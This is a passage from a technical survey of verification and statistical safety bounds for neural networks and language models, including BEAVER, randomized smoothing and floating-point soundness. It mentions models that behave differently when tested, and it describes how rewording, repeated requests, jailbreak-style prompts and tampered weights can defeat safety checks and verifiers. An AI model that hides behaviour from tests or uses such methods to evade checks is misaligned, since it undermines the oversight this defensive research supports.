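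Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for a typical error of $\varepsilon$. In a network with $n$ units per layer, one run takes about $n^2$ operations, so the total cost is proportional to

$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{for sampling, and} \quad \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{for the new method.}$$

Wu and colleagues prove this for networks with a fixed number of layers and units that compute polynomials, and for errors no larger than about $1/n$. In their experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions did as well as around 1,000 times as much sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the highest order did worse than sampling.

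The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's final sum exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities near two in a million, which are 100 times too small to measure with that many samples, the typical error was below 30 percent.

These results cover networks that are very different from trained language models. The weights were random, and the guarantee applies only to the average over random weights, so a trained network could violate it badly. The inputs came from a normal distribution, whereas no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. The networks also had no attention layers. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because partly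 trained weights are no longer random. They expect that an estimator for trained networks would need the training history to separate the structure that training created from what remains random.

### Approximate counting

A tester who has a verifier can also count failing inputs approximately. The method of Marzari and colleagues, called CountingProVe, works on a box of inputs:

1. Find some failing inputs by sampling, and cut the box so that about half of them lie on each side.
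2. Flip a coin to choose one side, and discard the other.
3. Repeat until an exact counter can finish the remaining box within a fraction of a second.
4. Multiply its count by $2^s$, where $s$ is the number of cuts.

Each failing input remains after $s$ coin flips with probability $2^{-s}$, so the estimate is correct on average even if the cuts are uneven. To get a lower bound, the method computes $t$ independent estimates, divides each by $2^{\beta}$, and keeps the smallest. A quantity that is never negative exceeds $2^{\beta}$ times its average with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$, so all $t$ estimates are still too high after the division with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. Marzari and colleagues set $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, so this probability is less than 0.8 percent. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

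For one of the ACAS Xu networks, the method bounded a rule's violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 percent after four hours. An exact counter had not finished after 24 hours. Plain sampling can give an equally narrow interval with 99 percent confidence in about a second on a network of that size, because Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 13,000 random runs.

CountingProVe is also poorly suited to very low failure rates. With these settings, dividing by $2^{0.02}$ is enough to keep the upper bound on the failure rate above about 1.4 percent, even for a network that never fails. About 330 random tests without a failure give the same bound.

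Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) acknowledge in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* that methods based on plain sampling are orders of magnitude faster, but warn that they can miss very small violation rates. An exact count avoids this problem, but CountingProVe avoids it only partly, because it uses sampled failures to place its cuts. If sampling finds no failures, a coin flip may discard the whole failing region, and one such loss in 350 attempts makes the lower bound zero.

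### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can sometimes support a claim about every input in a region. Randomized smoothing does this by replacing the original classifier with one that makes many noisy copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise added to each pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

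Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if one label has a probability of at least $p_A > \tfrac12$ under this noise, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p_A$, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof uses the fact that a small shift in the centre of the noise can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount. For $p_A = 0.99$, the centre can move by $2.33\sigma$ before the label's probability could fall to one half.

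The tester doesn't know $p_A$ exactly, so they bound it by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the probability of any other label is below $6.9/100{,}000$ with 99.9 percent confidence, and the certified distance is about $3.8\sigma$. Doubling that distance at the same noise level would take about $5 \times 10^{14}$ copies. Adding more noise also extends the distance, but it makes the image harder to recognise.

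The certificate works for a network of any size and requires no access to its weights. It holds even if an adversary chooses the worst image within the certified distance, because the operator controls the noise. However, each answer requires many runs of the network, and the certificate does not apply to the network without the noise.

It is weakest when an adversary may change every pixel a little. Changing each of $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ moves the image a distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the certified distance is 0.58. This allows a change of about 2.7/255 in every value of an image with 3,072 values, but only 0.4/255 in an image with 150,528 values, which is less than one step of brightness.

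Choosing a different kind of noise doesn't solve the problem. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in 2020 that protecting against a fixed change in every pixel requires noise per pixel that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, whatever its distribution. For large images, noise of that size can hide the picture.

### When deployment inputs differ from the tests

A bound on the violation rate applies unchanged in deployment only if the inputs there follow the tested distribution. If the distributions differ but no input is more than $k$ times as likely in deployment as in testing, the violation rate in deployment is at most $k$ times the rate under the tested distribution, so $n$ clean tests bound it at $3k/n$. With $k = 10$, a bound of $10^{-9}$ requires 30 billion clean tests.

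Ordinary users can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer by rewording a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the chatbot. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated harm probability rose from $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ under the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such increases, but new samples confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and to 61 percent of the rewordings with the highest estimates.

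Angell and colleagues also try to forecast the highest harm probability among many requests. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests whose harm probability is at most $\tau$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ independent requests exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. For example, if one request in 1,000 exceeds $\tau$, a set of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one that does. Estimates from 30 percent of the rewordings predicted the other 70 percent well. Because the split was random, both parts contained rewordings of the same requests, so the result shows that the forecast works for new wordings but does not test it on new kinds of request.

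The assumption fails when an adversary chooses the inputs. Someone who knows the single bad combination of sensor readings can raise the valve controller's violation rate from about $10^{-24}$ to 1 by sending only that combination. An attacker targeting a chatbot may not need a special prompt. If each answer to a request has a $10^{-4}$ probability of being harmful, repeating the request 10,000 times gives a 63 percent chance of at least one harmful answer.

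Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution that gives every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. This could in principle expose even a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. But ruling out failure on every input requires an estimated failure rate below the smallest probability of any input, which is at most $2^{-100}$ for 100-bit inputs.

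## Bounds on what language models say

A classifier or controller gives one output for each input, but a chatbot can give different responses to the same prompt. It draws each token at random, with probabilities its language model assigns, until it draws a marker that ends the response. A verifier therefore has to bound the probability of a harmful response. If we count the random draws as part of the input, this probability is a violation rate.

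The number of possible responses also grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a single prompt has more than $10^{165}$ possible responses of 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. Some guarantees for language models apply to one prompt, others to a distribution of prompts, and a few are intended to cover every prompt in a set.

### A program decides what counts as harmful

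Nobody has a complete formal definition of a harmful response. A verifier therefore relies on a checking program that reads a response and labels it safe or violating, and any guarantee concerns those labels. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use three such programs:

- **Privacy.** The program looks for any of 3,294 email addresses from a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron.
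- **Insecure code.** It compares C and C++ code with 26 text patterns and 38 syntax patterns that often indicate a vulnerability.
- **Toxicity.** A classifier called Detoxify scores the response, which counts as violating if it or any beginning of it scores at least 0.5.

These programs can produce both false positives and false negatives. In one of the published privacy prompts, several addresses repeat their owners' names, so a model could guess such an address without having memorised it, and the program would still report a leak. Detoxify, a neural network, may miss an unusual insult. Wadhwa and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure, and that ordinary benchmarks depend on the same programs.

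### Searching the most probable responses first

The probability that a model answers the prompt $x$ with the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

$$\mu(t_1 \dots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x,\, t_1 \dots t_{i-1}).$$

The probability of a safe response is the sum of $\mu$ over all complete responses that the checking program accepts. BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, bounds this sum by exploring a tree in which each branch adds a token. It starts with an empty response, which has probability 1, and works as follows:

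1. Select the unresolved sequence with the highest probability.
2. If the sequence is a complete response, run the checking program and record it as safe or violating.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model on it once. This single run, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every next token, and each longer sequence joins the unresolved ones.
4. Repeat until no unresolved sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until the budget of forward passes runs out.

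Suppose a prompt asks for a password, and the checking program rejects any response that contains it. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search might go like this:

| Selected sequence | Probability | What happens | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.00 | Splits into "No" (0.50), "Sorry" (0.40) and "Sure" (0.10) | 0 | 1 |
| "No" | 0.50 | The response ends here | 0 | 1 |
| "No", complete | 0.50 | Safe | 0.50 | 1 |
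| "Sorry" | 0.40 | The response ends here | 0.50 | 1 |
| "Sorry", complete | 0.40 | Safe | 0.90 | 1 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | Splits into the password (0.08) and other text (0.02) | 0.90 | 1 |
| "Sure" and the password | 0.08 | The response ends here | 0.90 | 1 |
| The same, complete | 0.08 | Violating | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The safe responses have a total probability of 0.90, the violating one has 0.08, and 0.02 remains unresolved. The probability of a safe response is therefore at least 0.90, if everything unresolved is violating, and at most 0.92, if it is all safe. Both bounds hold after every step of the search, so a user can stop at any time.

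BEAVER can also label a sequence as violating before it is complete if nothing that follows could make it safe. In the example, this would save the last of the five forward passes, because a response that contains the password is a violation however it ends. To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable next tokens at each step and adds the probability of the rest to the upper bound, so the bounds remain sound.

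### Why a small tolerance can leave a wide gap

The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved sequence but not their total probability. If 100,000 sequences with a probability of $10^{-6}$ each remain unresolved, their total probability is 0.1, so the two bounds are at least 0.1 apart.

In the worst case, the search does not narrow the bounds at all. Suppose a model always has two equally likely next tokens and never finishes in fewer than 20 tokens. After ten tokens, each sequence has a probability of $2^{-10}$, just under 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would make 1,023 forward passes and stop with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.

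Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer forward passes than BEAVER. Adding a token never raises a sequence's probability, so every such verifier has to extend all the incomplete sequences whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those. The theorem does not imply that BEAVER settles the most prompts. On one model's coding prompts, a rule that favoured branches where the search had already found violations settled 178 of 300 prompts, compared with BEAVER's 157, but used 30 percent more forward passes.

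Lowering the tolerance narrowed the gap slowly for the same model, Qwen3-4B:

| Tolerance | Gap, code | Forward passes, code | Gap, toxicity | Forward passes, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

These are averages over 300 prompts per task. On the toxicity task, reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 required 50 times as many forward passes and removed only a third of the gap.

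### What BEAVER established about five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. They capped responses at 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that more than 10 percent of responses violate the specification, as safe if it proves that at most 10 percent do, and as open otherwise. The password prompt counts as safe by this standard, although the model reveals the password 8 percent of the time.

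| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

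Of the 4,500 combinations of model and prompt, BEAVER proved 2,329 risky and 1,073 safe. Every prompt came with instructions designed to break the model's safety training, so these numbers don't apply to ordinary use.

Proving that a model is safe is harder than proving that it is risky, partly because a model can refuse in many different words. Each wording may be too improbable for BEAVER to resolve, even if nearly all of them are harmless. Checking incomplete responses also helps mainly to detect violations, because any response that opens with toxic text is already a violation, while one that opens politely could still become toxic.

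BEAVER's search averaged 19 forward passes per prompt on privacy, 1,139 on code and 538 on toxicity. With 32 prompts running at once, all 300 prompts of a task took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two for the largest model). On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier based on sampling, which used 4.4 times as many forward passes. BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky on code, and almost the same number on privacy.

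The sampling verifier in this comparison draws responses at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones it has seen, so a repeated response uses forward passes without changing the total. An ordinary statistical test, which would use confidence levels instead, would do much better. A violation rate of 10 percent or less would produce 10 toxic responses in a sample of 20 less than once in 100,000 tries, so such a result would be strong evidence of a higher rate. And 29 clean responses are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10 percent. At 32 tokens each, they take at most 928 forward passes, which is similar to what BEAVER uses. BEAVER's bounds still have the advantage that an unlucky sample cannot make them wrong.

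BEAVER is poorly suited to proving that violations are very rare, because its upper bound on the violation rate counts everything unresolved as a violation. For Qwen3-4B, the upper bound still averaged more than 15 percent at the smallest tolerance. Three million samples without a violation would bound the rate at one in a million, though only with 95 percent confidence.

The guarantees cover only the tokens up to the cap, so they don't cover harmful text that begins at the 33rd token. They also hold only if the software draws tokens with exactly the model's probabilities. Many chatbots favour the more probable tokens, which changes the violation rate. BEAVER needs access to the model's probabilities, so it can be used only on models with public weights or by developers testing their own models.

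### Proving only that harm is possible

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful responses only. The total probability of the harmful responses they find is a lower bound on the violation rate for one prompt.

To find harmful responses quickly, the method computes the average difference between the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. The search then favours probable sequences whose activations point in the harmful direction given by this difference. The bound holds even if this rule guides the search poorly, because the bound counts only harmful responses that the search has found, each with its exact probability. Importance sampling, by contrast, can overestimate the violation rate by chance.

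For one prompt to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, about 1,000 tokens of computation were enough to prove that the violation rate is at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful response, so the rate is below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The two bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so the true rate could be anywhere from negligible to serious.

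The search also found an unlikely token that, once the model produced it, reliably led to harmful text. Developers can use such examples in further training. However, in three of their four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would also count as harmful.

A one-sided bound can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the one-sided method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On the toxicity task, it proved 6 prompts risky for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER proved 8 and 47.

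### From one prompt to a distribution

To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues defined a distribution of 4,096 to 10,000 equally likely prompts for each task by combining each of 32 to 50 basic requests with 100 to 200 adversarial sets of instructions. The 300 prompts in their experiments are random draws from these distributions, so the number that BEAVER proves risky gives a confidence interval for the share of the whole distribution that it would prove risky.

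With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the privacy prompts are risky for each model. For code, the lower bound is at least 27 percent for each model and 46 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxicity, the lower bound ranges from 14 percent for Qwen3-4B to 90 percent for Gemma-3-12B. The introduction to *BEAVER* gives 42 percent for all three tasks, but the detailed results support this only for privacy.

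The true shares may be higher, because the calculation counts open prompts as not risky. The same method gives a lower bound on the share of safe prompts. BEAVER proved 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts safe for Qwen3-4B, so with 95 percent confidence, at least 41 percent of that distribution is safe by the 10 percent standard.

These distributions are small enough to check completely. At the reported speed of 4.7 seconds per prompt, BEAVER could process all 4,096 coding prompts in under five and a half hours. The result would cover every prompt on the list and need no confidence level. But users can type prompts that are not on any list, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about $10^{103}$ prompts of 20 tokens.

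A similar mix of exact and statistical guarantees applies to reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain is too long for the tree search, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and used BEAVER to bound the answer after each one. This tests whether an auditor can judge the answer by reading the chain.

On toxicity, only 15 of the 404 chains in which the model decided to refuse were followed by an answer that BEAVER proved risky. On code, 91 of the 213 chains whose draft code passed the checking program were followed by a risky answer. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the line that needed checking, and the answer then supplied an insecure version of that line. A risky answer after a passing draft therefore does not necessarily mean that the model replaced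 secure code with insecure code.

### Conversations and agents

A user can approach a harmful request through a series of innocent questions, so testing each question separately may miss the danger. *Lumos* (2025) describes a way to write distributions of conversations as short programs. For example, a program can define a graph of questions in which each path is the user's side of a conversation. The specification forbids a harmful response at any turn.

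Sampling works for conversations much as it does for single prompts, with each whole conversation counted as one behaviour. If 30 of 300 sampled conversations contain a harmful response, the violation rate is between about 7 and 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of turns. The guarantee covers only the distribution from which the conversations were sampled.

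A second approach derives the guarantee from bounds on each turn, so the guarantee weakens as the number of turns grows. If the probability of staying safe at each turn is at least 0.99, whatever happened before, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 turns is only $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping conversations into modes according to their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. Each mode and each move between modes has its own safety bound. If the bound is 0.999 for a turn within a mode and 0.99 for a move, a 20-turn conversation with only one move is safe with a probability of at least 0.97. The final bound uses the worst path that the graph of modes allows, so it would fall back to 0.82 if a user could change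 modes at every turn. It covers every conversation that follows the graph, but only if the bound for each mode holds for every conversation in it, which random samples alone cannot establish.

A language model acting as an agent can also choose the wrong tool. Wadhwa and colleagues report that in 2025 Jehyeok Yeon and colleagues developed a statistical certificate for tool selection. A certificate for tool selection doesn't cover how the agent then uses the tool.

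### Every prompt in a set

A verifier can cover many prompts at once by bounding the model's internal values over a region of inputs, as verifiers do for image classifiers. This is difficult for transformers, and in many cases the leading competition tools failed even on small vision transformers. The verifier also needs a region of inputs suited to text. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner et al., 2025) proposes verifying language models against synonym substitutions, with applications to gender bias and toxic text detection.

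Replacing words with synonyms can produce almost ten million versions of a sentence if each of ten words has five possible forms. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a convex region and combine the regions into one set. That set contains every version of the sentence, along with many points that match no actual words.

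Ladner and Althoff aim to verify tools for reading a model's internal state rather than the safety of its outputs. Researchers often replace part of a model with a simpler network whose units are easier to interpret, and a safety auditor may rely on those units to spot a dangerous request. Ladner and Althoff prove upper bounds on the difference between the simpler network and the original for individual layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The differences grow in later layers. Training the simpler network with a verifier's bounds reduced the proven bound on the difference by about 90 percent in one layer.

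Current verifiers can't handle the full model in this way, so Ladner and Althoff build the region for each layer from the activations of sampled sentences. A version of the sentence they did not sample may therefore fall outside the region. They propose to rule this out by proving that every possible output of each layer lies inside the region verified for the next, but at layer 6 the verified region is still about five times too small.

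A proof of robustness also requires a robust model. GPT-2 changed its most likely next token for 21 percent of the paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym. For those sentences, the specification that synonyms leave that token unchanged is false, so no verifier could prove it.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to guarantee that the most likely next token of the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2 stays the same for every small change to an input's embedding. The method approximates the model near that input and multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor. At a radius of 0.002, a factor of 1.5 certified 54 percent of the inputs. Raising the factor to 2 removed the false certificates found in tests but lowered the share certified to 40 percent.

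The method produced no false certificates in 450 tests with the larger factor, but it may still fail on an untested input. A radius of 0.002 is also so small that the region probably contains no other ordinary word. The certificate covers only one token, while a response may contain hundreds.

### Replacing the model with an automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier limited to running a model may have to try every input up to the length limit. They propose translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a fixed number of states. Each token moves the automaton between states and multiplies a running weight, and the weights of all possible paths add up to the probability of the text.

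An automaton makes it possible to calculate some probabilities over texts of every length. Suppose one with a single state produces a forbidden token with probability 0.001 at each step, ends the text with probability 0.1, and otherwise continues. The probability $p$ that the forbidden token ever appears then satisfies

$$p = 0.001 + 0.899\,p,$$

so $p$ is about 0.0099. Nobody has to list the responses.

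The translation covers a transformer with one layer and has two steps. In the first, a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, takes over the work of attention. Attention computes a weighted average over the earlier tokens, with weights that depend on a query from the latest one. For a given query, a recurrent network can compute this average by keeping running totals. (The published formulas divide by the total weight twice, but leaving out the last division corrects them.)

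The network needs the query before it processes the first token. In a one-layer model without position labels, the query depends only on the latest token, so the network could keep separate totals for each token in the vocabulary. With more layers, the query depends on all the earlier text, so this no longer works.

The second step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output on the two joined. The number of independent rows equals the number of states an exact automaton needs, and keeping only the most important patterns gives an approximate automaton. Agarwal and colleagues limit the length of the beginnings and endings, but with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, beginnings of up to two tokens still require about 2.5 billion rows.

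They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's responses follow nearly the same distribution as an automaton's. The test needs only samples, so it could apply to a model whose weights are secret. It measures distance by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all texts. If this distance is at most 0.02, the two probabilities of any set of texts differ by at most 0.01. Since the automaton's probability for the forbidden token is 0.0099, the model's could then be anywhere from 0 to about 0.02.

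## Why a verified model can fail once deployed

The usual 64-bit number format keeps 53 significant binary digits. The next number it can store after $2^{53}$, about nine quadrillion, is $2^{53}+2$, so a computer that adds 1 to $2^{53}$ rounds the result back to $2^{53}$. The sum of three numbers can therefore depend on the order of addition:

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

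A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of numbers, and the order of addition, which affects rounding, can change from one run to the next. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a graphics processor handling a single request may compute a sum of four numbers as $(a+b)+(c+d)$, so that two of its parts can work at once. With four requests, it has enough work for both parts, so it adds each request's numbers from left to right. A language model's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

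Most verifiers prove statements about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, so rounding may make the deployed network behave differently. The deployed model may also receive inputs that the proof or tests didn't cover, the specification may omit a requirement, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. With extra computation, verifiers can account for rounding and cover more of the inputs that occur in use, but computation can't determine what the specification should have required. Running more tests doesn't help if the model detects them.

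### Proofs about ideal networks

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a small example of the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic. A proof that the function $x/(1+|x|)$ never falls as $x$ rises is correct for real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the function falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.000003$.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate robustness proofs. They chose images for which a complete verifier could barely prove robustness, then searched for a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. They tried this with five standard ways of computing the same network and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. A fast method with larger rounding errors than the others accounted for 32 of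 the 82.

A verifier could leave a margin for error by proving robustness up to a distance of 0.1 but reporting it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this does not guarantee robustness, because some networks have much larger errors than others.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a correct bound on a network's ideal output may not hold for its output on real hardware. They tested eight verifiers on networks designed to behave differently on different machines, and all eight could be misled. Two of the networks labelled 98 percent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.1 percent at another. Each verifier missed the failure when it occurred at a precision other than the one the verifier used.

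Rounding seems to matter much less in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found them only at tiny distances and found none at the distances people normally use, which were at least 70,000 times as large. Murray then altered the weights as an adversary might. Each classifier lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but 24, 204 and 370 of their certified test images now had counterexamples at the normal distance. An auditor should therefore worry more about rounding when the network comes from an unknown supplier.

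### When a tolerance changes the answer

Rounding also makes it hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Suppose a network's output must not exceed 0.9 and its true maximum is 0.89995, so the specification holds. If judges accept any counterexample within 0.0001 of the limit, an input that produces 0.89995 counts as a violation, and the safe network is judged unsafe. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of the verification competition had this problem because they accepted counterexamples within a fixed tolerance. In principle, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct.

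Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. The counterexample counts against tools that returned "holds" only if its output, computed with a fixed version of a standard program, breaks the limit. If the output falls short of breaking the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still scores, but the other tools lose no points.

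So in borderline cases, opposite answers can still both earn points. Ladner and colleagues regard this as a compromise, because the reference program also rounds its results, and a different version or processor might put the same input on the other side of the limit.

### What sound arithmetic costs

One remedy is to include rounding errors in the proof. Murray's method starts from a number $L$ that limits how fast the winning label's lead over another label can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is $m$, no exact computation can change the label within a distance $\epsilon$ as long as $m > L\epsilon$. To cover real hardware, Murray requires

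$$m > L\epsilon + E,$$

where $E$ bounds the effect of rounding at the image and everywhere within $\epsilon$ of it. With a lead of 1, $L = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the check succeeds if $E$ is below 0.4. It takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a calculation of seconds to minutes for each network.

| Classifier | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, 32-bit | Certified, 32-bit with measurements |
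|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column shows the results when $E$ is tightened by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic. CIFAR-10 lost the most because its inputs are very large compared with the changes the proof allows. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the computation, while $L\epsilon$ grows only with the allowed change. A network of the same design that reads handwritten characters lost 1.2 percentage points. The method certified nothing at 16 bits, a common precision for language models.

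Jia and Rinard consider two ways to eliminate rounding errors. The first is to use exact arithmetic in both the verifier and the network, but they knew of no deep-learning library that offers this, and it would probably be slow. The second is to quantize the network so that every correct result is a multiple of a fixed step, which must be more than twice the largest possible error. If the step is 0.01 and errors stay below 0.001, a computed value of 0.3704 must stand for 0.37, so rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 removes the error.

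A verifier could instead analyse the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such programs, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, they gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 percent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

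Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds hold for a real machine when the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and accounts for the machine's precision and rounding. If the order of addition is unknown, the verifier has to find the order that gives the worst result. There are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten numbers in pairs, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

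Fixing the order of arithmetic operations slows a language model down, because the processor can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a test with 32 simultaneous requests, Zhao and colleagues found that one step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the usual fixed-order routines, and 32.6 with their own system. Their system adds dummy requests to keep every batch the same size, so the processor can still use most of its fast routines. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 percent drop in throughput when a single request needed a fixed order, because every other request in the batch also had to use the slower routines.

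Servers' existing deterministic modes don't eliminate every source of variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang, and found that Gemma3-4B's next-token scores sometimes changed with the batch size and with how the server divided up the prompt. Their own server comes with a machine-checked proof that the same prompt and settings always produce the same scores, whatever else the server is doing. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, and the proof relies on an unverified compiler. Such a guarantee would let an auditor apply bounds on a model's token probabilities to the deployed model, provided the audited and deployed models use the same configuration.

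### Inputs that nobody covered

Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier is robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, for all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Each of the 3,072 values in an image can take at most five of its 256 levels within that limit, so the proofs together cover less than one in $10^{5246}$ of all possible images. Most of the uncovered images are noise that no camera would produce, but they also include nearly every new photograph. Even two pictures of the same street, taken a second apart, will usually differ by more than 2/255 in at least one pixel value.

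Certified accuracy therefore measures how often a verifier can prove robustness, so a figure of 60 percent suggests that it could do so for about 60 percent of new photographs from the same source. A certifier as fast as Murray's could check each photograph as it arrives and pass any it can't certify to a person. This would extend the robustness guarantee to images nobody had anticipated.

A model's violation rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Suppose a driving system misses a pedestrian in one in ten foggy scenes and one in a million clear ones. If 0.1 percent of the test scenes are foggy, the measured rate is about one in 10,000. In a month when 30 percent of scenes are foggy, the rate is 3 percent, about 300 times as high, although the network has not changed. Testers who measured the rates for fog and clear weather separately can recompute the total for any mix of the two,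 but they have no rate for snow if they never tested in it.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A proof about a moving machine also relies on assumptions about where the machine starts, how it responds to its controls and how accurate its sensors are. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, check such assumptions while the machine runs. Their proofs show that the system is safe if two assumptions hold. A monitor for each assumption uses recent sensor readings to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.72 that the guarantee applies, but this treats the assumptions as independent. If they aren't, the probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8.

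Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems. In 2,002 runs, a neural network had to drive an underpowered car out of a valley within 110 steps. The proof assumed the gentler of two slopes, but each run used one of the two slopes at random. In another 194 runs, a network had to keep an underwater vehicle between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and there was a one-in-three chance that a fin would jam.

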